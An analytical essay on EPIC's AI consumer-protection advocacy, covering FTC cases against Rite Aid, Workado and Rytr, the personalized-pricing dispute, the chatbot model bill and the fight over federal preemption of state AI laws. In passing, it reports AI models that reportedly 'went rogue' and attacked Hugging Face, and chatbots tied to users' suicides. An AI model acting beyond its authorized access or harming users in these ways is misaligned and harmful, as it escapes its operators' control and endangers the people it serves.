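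EPIC also wanted OpenAI to follow Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than three months after EPIC filed. EPIC can fairly reply that the order was in force when it complained and that Section 5 has not changed, so the charges survive. But the Commission is very unlikely to make a company obey a revoked order. The revocation also suggests that an executive order is a poor example of an "established" policy, since the next president can end it in a day.

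EPIC's claim that consumers received "no benefit" in return for their data is harder to defend. EPIC's best reply is to rely on its comparison with more careful ways of building the same products. The Commission makes a similar comparison in its draft on pricing, where it says that any benefits of personalized prices "may also be realized without concealing" how companies set them. But a shop can disclose its pricing methods fairly cheaply, whereas OpenAI could argue that stricter limits on training data would make its models worse.

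Speaking for himself, Mufarrige has also argued that buyers often care less about privacy than about price or function, so a company's statements about privacy "may be less likely to be material". If the Commission adopts that view, showing that a privacy policy is false may not be enough to support EPIC's deception charges. EPIC could respond by citing the Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, under which express claims are presumed to be material. OpenAI's assurance that its models do not store copies of their training information was an express claim.

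### Rite Aid, Workado and Rytr

The Commission came closest to EPIC's approach in December 2023, in its case against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy or train its staff properly, and employees followed, searched or accused customers whom the software had wrongly matched. The FTC charged that this was unfair, and Rite Aid settled by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

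Rite Aid's failure to test its software was part of the violation, and EPIC says the same should be true for HireVue and OpenAI. But the Commission could also cite thousands of false matches and the treatment of innocent shoppers, while EPIC had no comparable evidence against HireVue.

Workado was a simpler case. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-generated text as 98.3% accurate. In internal tests, the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing, little better than chance, because the model behind it could effectively classify only academic text. The Commission charged Workado with deception and issued its complaint in August 2025. The present Commission favors this kind of AI case, which Mufarrige calls "pro-growth" because, he argues, customers will not adopt a new technology if sellers lie about it.

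EPIC (2025) supported the proposed settlement with Workado but asked the Commission to have an independent auditor check the company's claims and to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The unfairness charge would have made little difference to Workado, but it could help EPIC argue in later cases against companies that sell unreliable AI without promising any particular accuracy.

The Rytr case is the worst news for EPIC. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for generating customer reviews. In 2024 the Commission charged that the service was unfair and that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities for deception because users could post the reviews as if they were real. Rytr accepted a consent order. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the Commission set the order aside,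 citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

As Mufarrige summarizes them, the Commission's reasons apply well beyond fake reviews. A supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing materials or an inherently deceptive or unfair product, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5. The 2024 complaint alleged none of these things. It also did not show that injury was likely, and it did not address what Mufarrige calls "the obvious countervailing benefits AI provides".

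EPIC's third count against OpenAI is open to the same objections. EPIC alleged that OpenAI knew its models were prone to errors and bias, which is different from knowing that a particular customer would break the law. EPIC could fairly reply that Rytr's users had to decide to deceive people, whereas an honest business can build a chatbot on OpenAI's model and mislead its customers unintentionally, because the falsehood comes from the model. That is closer to the old underwear case, where the false claim was already on the label when the product reached the shop, although the label was false on every garment and a language model's answers are often true.

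One precedent Mufarrige cites offers EPIC a more promising argument. In 1963 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against the Waltham Watch Company, which had licensed its trademark to other firms. Waltham knew from complaints that these firms were using its name to make people think the company still made the products in Massachusetts. To use that precedent, EPIC would need to find a business that was deceiving people with OpenAI's models, then show that OpenAI had learned of the deception and kept supplying the business. EPIC's evidence about Snapchat's My AI did not show all of this.

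### The dispute over personalized pricing

The latest disagreement concerns businesses that use personal data to set each customer's price. The FTC calls this personalized pricing, and EPIC calls it surveillance pricing. On August 19, 2026, the Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy on the practice, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

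The Commission wrote in the draft that Congress had not given it authority to prohibit personalized pricing "in all circumstances". Some prices, such as insurance premiums, have always depended on the customer. But where people reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price, the Commission wants a business to disclose clearly that a price is personalized, how it was personalized, and what types of data were used. A business that hides this is probably violating Section 5. One of the Commission's examples is a grocery chain that charges a customer more for milk because its data shows that several children live in her home.

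EPIC and four other groups replied on September 25 that disclosure was not enough, because it "does not lower the price charged" or return the customer's data. They argued that the practice meets every part of the unfairness test and asked the Commission to withdraw its statement about the limits of its authority. They also asked it to consider a ban under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission make rules against specific unfair or deceptive practices. This was a tougher position than EPIC had taken in February, when it joined other groups in asking for a rule that would make companies tell consumers about such pricing (EPIC, 2026).

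The Commission agrees with its critics that a higher price can be a substantial injury, and in a footnote it declines to say whether some personalized pricing is unfair even when companies fully disclose it. The two sides differ mainly on whether customers who know about the pricing can reasonably avoid it. The Commission thinks they could shop elsewhere, use private browsing or decide not to buy. Consumer Reports, quoted in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* (Novak, 2026), objects that shoppers should not have to read detailed disclosures for every item.

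EPIC's case is strongest when the customer has no time to compare prices. The Commission also gives the example of a ride-hailing company that charges someone more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggests a life-threatening emergency. The passenger will probably pay no matter what the app discloses. A general ban on personalized pricing is harder to justify under the unfairness test because some people pay less. The Commission cites research in which some consumers gained and others lost, and EPIC would have to show that the losses outweighed the gains across very different markets.

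A new FTC study may produce better evidence. On October 28, the FTC (2026) announced that it had ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices, even though it had halted an earlier study of the subject in 2025. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. This is another Section 6(b) study, so the Commission has not accused any of them of breaking the law. The Commission also wants to know whether ride-hailing and delivery companies use personal data to set workers' pay. In particular, it is asking whether they use the data to find the lowest amount a worker will accept, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond.

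## The harms EPIC describes and the laws it wants

EPIC makes its case for new AI laws in two reports, both called "Generating Harms". The first, *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* by Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023), came out six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sequel, *Generating Harms* by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, followed in May 2024. EPIC wrote the first report partly to educate lawmakers, and argued that AI companies, by rushing untested tools into everyday products, had shown they could not regulate themselves.

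### How EPIC sorts harms

American privacy lawsuits often fail because judges see no real injury when nobody has lost money or been physically hurt. In 2022 the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove published a typology of seven kinds of privacy harm that courts could recognize: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms restrict or distort people's choices, for instance by manipulating them or keeping information from them. Relationship harms damage the trust between people.

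EPIC combines this typology with one by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who showed that commercial facial analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Her main categories are loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization, which includes increased surveillance and the reinforcement of stereotypes. EPIC alleged loss of opportunity in its complaint against HireVue, whose software could keep a person from getting a job.

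EPIC's categories of harm overlap a good deal. Someone who is falsely accused can lose her reputation, job and marriage, so EPIC lists several kinds of harm under each topic. This works well enough as a checklist, but anyone who used it to count harms would count some of them twice.

EPIC's categories of harm are also broader than the injuries the FTC usually accepts. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Commission wrote that emotional and other subjective harms will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Much of what EPIC documents is therefore better evidence for a new law than for a Section 5 case.

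### From a deepfake to a change in the law

The 2023 chapter on harassment, impersonation and extortion is a good example of EPIC's method. It includes the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who learned in April 2018 that a deepfake sex video of her was spreading online. Someone had used software to put her face into a pornographic film. Her address and phone details leaked, and she received death and rape threats. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the people who circulated the video wanted to silence a critic of the government, and they succeeded for months.

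The chapter then reviews the American laws that a victim might use. Many laws against nonconsensual pornography apply only if the person who published it intended to cause harm, and someone who makes a deepfake for his own amusement may not intend any. The victim often can't find out who made it. Two of the traditional privacy claims depend on private facts, but a deepfake may use only photos that the victim posted publicly, and the scene it depicts never happened. Defamation fits better, but a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the video was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which becomes harder as fakes become more convincing.

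Most of the chapter's proposals address one of these problems. EPIC wants criminal laws to require less proof of intent. It also wants privacy or copyright claims to cover fictional depictions made with reckless disregard for the victim. It suggests stricter rules for authenticating video in court and thinks the FTC and state attorneys general could treat commercial deepfakes as unfair and deceptive. It does not call for a general ban, which might violate the First Amendment.

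This is careful legal work, but Ayyub is an odd example. She lived in India, where American reforms would have done little for her, and her video predates the easy-to-use tools the report covers. Congress has since dealt with part of the intent problem. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent can be a crime if it causes harm, even if the publisher didn't intend any.

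Other chapters deal with subjects from scams and data security to copyright, labor and climate change. EPIC's main proposals in 2023 were to:

- limit by law the personal information that companies may use to train generative AI;
- require audits and impact assessments to prove that AI systems do not discriminate, and prohibit manipulative or unacceptably risky uses;
- make it illegal to deceive people deliberately about an election;
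- refuse AI companies broad immunity under Section 230, and hold businesses that use AI output jointly responsible with the companies that generate it;
- give antitrust agencies more money to deal with the concentration of data and computing power;
- seek court orders to halt systems that lack necessary safeguards, as Italy's privacy regulator had done.

For the first of these EPIC relied on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Congress never passed.

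In the sequel, EPIC kept its categories and added a "societal" one for damage to public trust in elections. Fergusson and colleagues also proposed that AI companies stop their tools from impersonating known political figures, and that Congress outlaw deliberate falsehoods about candidates and parties. Outlawing those falsehoods is much riskier than banning lies about polling places. Courts give political speech strong protection, and a government that could punish falsehoods about a party could easily abuse that power.

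### What the examples prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, and it can also expose a gap in the law, as in the deepfake chapter. But EPIC chose its cases because something went wrong in them, so they cannot show how common a harm is or whether AI has made it more common. EPIC calls its 2023 appendix of harms a "snapshot" and admits it could not cover everything.

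Some of the numbers in the reports don't measure how common harms from generative AI are. EPIC cites an estimate that Americans lost $39.5 billion to phone scams in 2022, but ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so the figure provides almost no evidence about generative AI. The reports also cite a test in which researchers gave Google's Bard chatbot 100 common conspiracy theories, and it produced text based on 78 of them without any context. That is a real failure rate for people trying to get falsehoods out of Bard, but ordinary users may have encountered them far less often.

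Causation is also hard to establish. In the sequel, EPIC describes a fake recording that spread days before a Slovak election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, but it might have lost without the recording.

The appendix also states that ChatGPT encouraged someone to commit suicide. EPIC may have meant the best-known case of this kind at the time, the death of a Belgian man, but that case involved a chatbot on an app called Chai, not ChatGPT.

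### Present harms and catastrophic risks

EPIC's lawyers believe that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI is already hurting. In their complaint against OpenAI, they objected that the company's work on "far-flung existential risks" did not address accuracy and bias. Ben Winters compared such risks to the film *I, Robot* in his introduction to the 2023 report. In the follow-up report, Calli Schroeder called talk of these risks an industry effort to "distract us with ideas of a dystopian future".

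Many people outside the industry share the concern about hypothetical dangers, though companies do have a reason to prefer talking about them, since nobody can sue over them. A week after EPIC (2023) announced its first report on May 23, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, responded to the charge of distraction by arguing that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms.

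People who put catastrophic risk first can also object to EPIC's reliance on documented cases. A state that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits can restore them, and regulators can learn from the mistake. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the first documented case would come too late. Counting only harms that have already happened gives such an event no weight, however likely it is. EPIC could fairly answer that speculation is a poor basis for law, and that agencies with small staffs have to set priorities. I see no conflict between most of the actual proposals, though. Independent testing before release, for example, would help prevent both kinds of harm.

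EPIC's position has shifted slightly. In its 2023 report, it described the attackers to worry about mostly as human hackers using AI. In its comment to the FTC of July 31, 2026, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC warns that the risks to consumers are growing and cites as evidence a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Says its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library". The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EPIC also speaks well of California's S.B. 53 in the comment. That law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

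### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In early 2026 EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, released a model bill for state legislatures. More than 70 organizations have endorsed it, according to EPIC. The bill's premise is that chatbots are "products, not people", so a company should be responsible for a chatbot that injures someone just as it would be for a phone charger that starts a fire.

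Under product liability law, an injured person can sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning, but whether software counts as a product has long been uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. Other courts may disagree, and a statute would settle that question in the states that passed it. Treating chatbots as products also helps plaintiffs overcome Section 230. Fergusson and colleagues explained in 2023 that some federal courts accept that such claims concern a company's own duty to design safe products rather than its role as a publisher.

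The comparison with a charger is limited because a charger does one thing, while a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has typed, sometimes over months. Even with a clear liability rule, a family may struggle to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused a death.

The rest of the bill mostly concerns data. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about her panic attacks. The company could not use the conversation to target advertising at her or to train a chatbot, and the bill would limit its use of the conversation to build a profile of her. For adults, the company would need affirmative consent before training on their messages. It would also need safeguards to stop the chatbot from presenting itself as a qualified source of medical, legal or financial advice. The rules for minors would require companies to know which users are under age, and checking ages usually means collecting more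 personal data, which is in tension with EPIC's goal of protecting privacy.

EPIC says that legislators have introduced the bill in "several states" but does not name the states or report that any has passed it. EPIC has also testified in Maryland on H.B. 952, a bill about companion chatbots.

Companies have already fought similar measures. Character Technologies argued in the Florida case that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output, a claim the judge declined to accept at that early stage. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which industry groups had opposed, because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that legislators were relying on anecdotes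 and high-profile incidents and needed empirical evidence, which the Commission's chatbot study could provide. He has a point that such cases don't show how common the harm is, but lawmakers don't normally wait to learn how often a product injures children before requiring its maker to take care.

EPIC also thinks regulators can use existing laws without waiting for the bill. In November 2025 it published a guide, *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens*, with three former federal officials, including Samuel Levine, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. EPIC's *Privacy Experts and Former Enforcers Team up to Create Guide* (2025) lists the laws they recommend using. State privacy laws restrict targeted advertising to minors and the sale of their data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent for collecting a child's data,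 and state and federal bans on unfair or deceptive practices cover false claims about a chatbot's safety or abilities. Some states also have laws on companion chatbots or AI mental health tools. Gaps in these laws help explain why EPIC still wants a new one. The federal children's law, for instance, covers only children under 13, so it would not protect the 15-year-old.

### State or federal rules

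A model bill for the states would have little effect if federal law overrode it, and Republicans in Washington have been trying to pass such a law since 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate, but seventeen Republican governors wrote to oppose it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar measure to a defense bill failed in December.

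Later that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). In March 2026, the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. The administration wants a light national system instead of "50 discordant state-level frameworks", according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). EPIC responded that the framework "Protects AI Companies, Not People".

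The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, more than three months late, after a 2–0 vote. It argues that consumers expect AI systems to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it is trying to obey a state law, according to the Commission's summary as reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC (2026) argues that a state law requiring such steering would conflict with Section 5 and be "impliedly preempted" to that extent. The Commission adds that a company may avoid deceiving consumers by clearly disclosing what its system prioritizes.

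According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026), the FTC does not consider false answers caused by technical limits a Section 5 problem in themselves, though a company may not misrepresent how often they occur. That would undercut EPIC's claim that OpenAI deceives people simply by releasing models it knows will make mistakes.

The Commission's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it accuses of coercing companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives". The original law banned algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that leads to decisions that disfavor people because of traits such as race. But Colorado had already repealed those rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

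Supporters of a single national rule argue that separate state laws are impractical for AI companies. The free-market think tank R Street argues in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that companies "cannot create fifty different versions of the same foundation model or chatbot" and will therefore follow the rules of the strictest large state everywhere, which it calls the "Sacramento effect". It says the resulting costs fall hardest on small firms and make the United States less attractive for AI development as it competes with China.

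EPIC replies that most state AI bills are narrow and that more than 80% of those introduced fail. It adds that California has some of the most AI laws of any state and most of the country's AI companies. The California point doesn't really answer R Street, because the state's rules apply to companies that serve Californians, wherever their offices are. EPIC's better argument is that states can try different rules and Congress can learn from the results, while a moratorium would end those experiments without replacing them.

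EPIC's main objection is that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that Congress has refused to do so. This is slightly too simple, since a state law can also give way to an existing federal statute if the two conflict. In its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), the tech policy group TechFreedom described the test, under which state consumer laws are valid unless they and the federal law cannot both stand. The Commission's offer of disclosure weakens its case under that test. If a company can follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, it can obey both governments, and there may be no conflict left.

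EPIC also denies that compliance deceives anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows what people want from the law, not what they assume when they read a chatbot's answer. The National Consumer Law Center goes further in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* and disputes that removing bias makes a system less accurate. If a tenant-screening model underrates reliable Black applicants, correcting the bias would make its scores more accurate.

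Several groups that rarely side with EPIC on regulation also dislike the proposal. R Street believes a national framework is ultimately a job for Congress and warns the Commission against "algorithmic speech-policing". In its *Public Comment*, the libertarian Cato Institute shares the worry about state laws but urges the Commission to show restraint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the proposal withdrawn because it believes the government should not be "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

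Comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would not bind a court, though a company might change its behavior to avoid an investigation.

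Congress may settle the question of preemption itself. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years. A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws would continue but that the new Congress could bring a federal standard. EPIC could not object that such a standard bypassed the legislature, and would have to argue about whether it was strong enough to replace the state laws EPIC has promoted.
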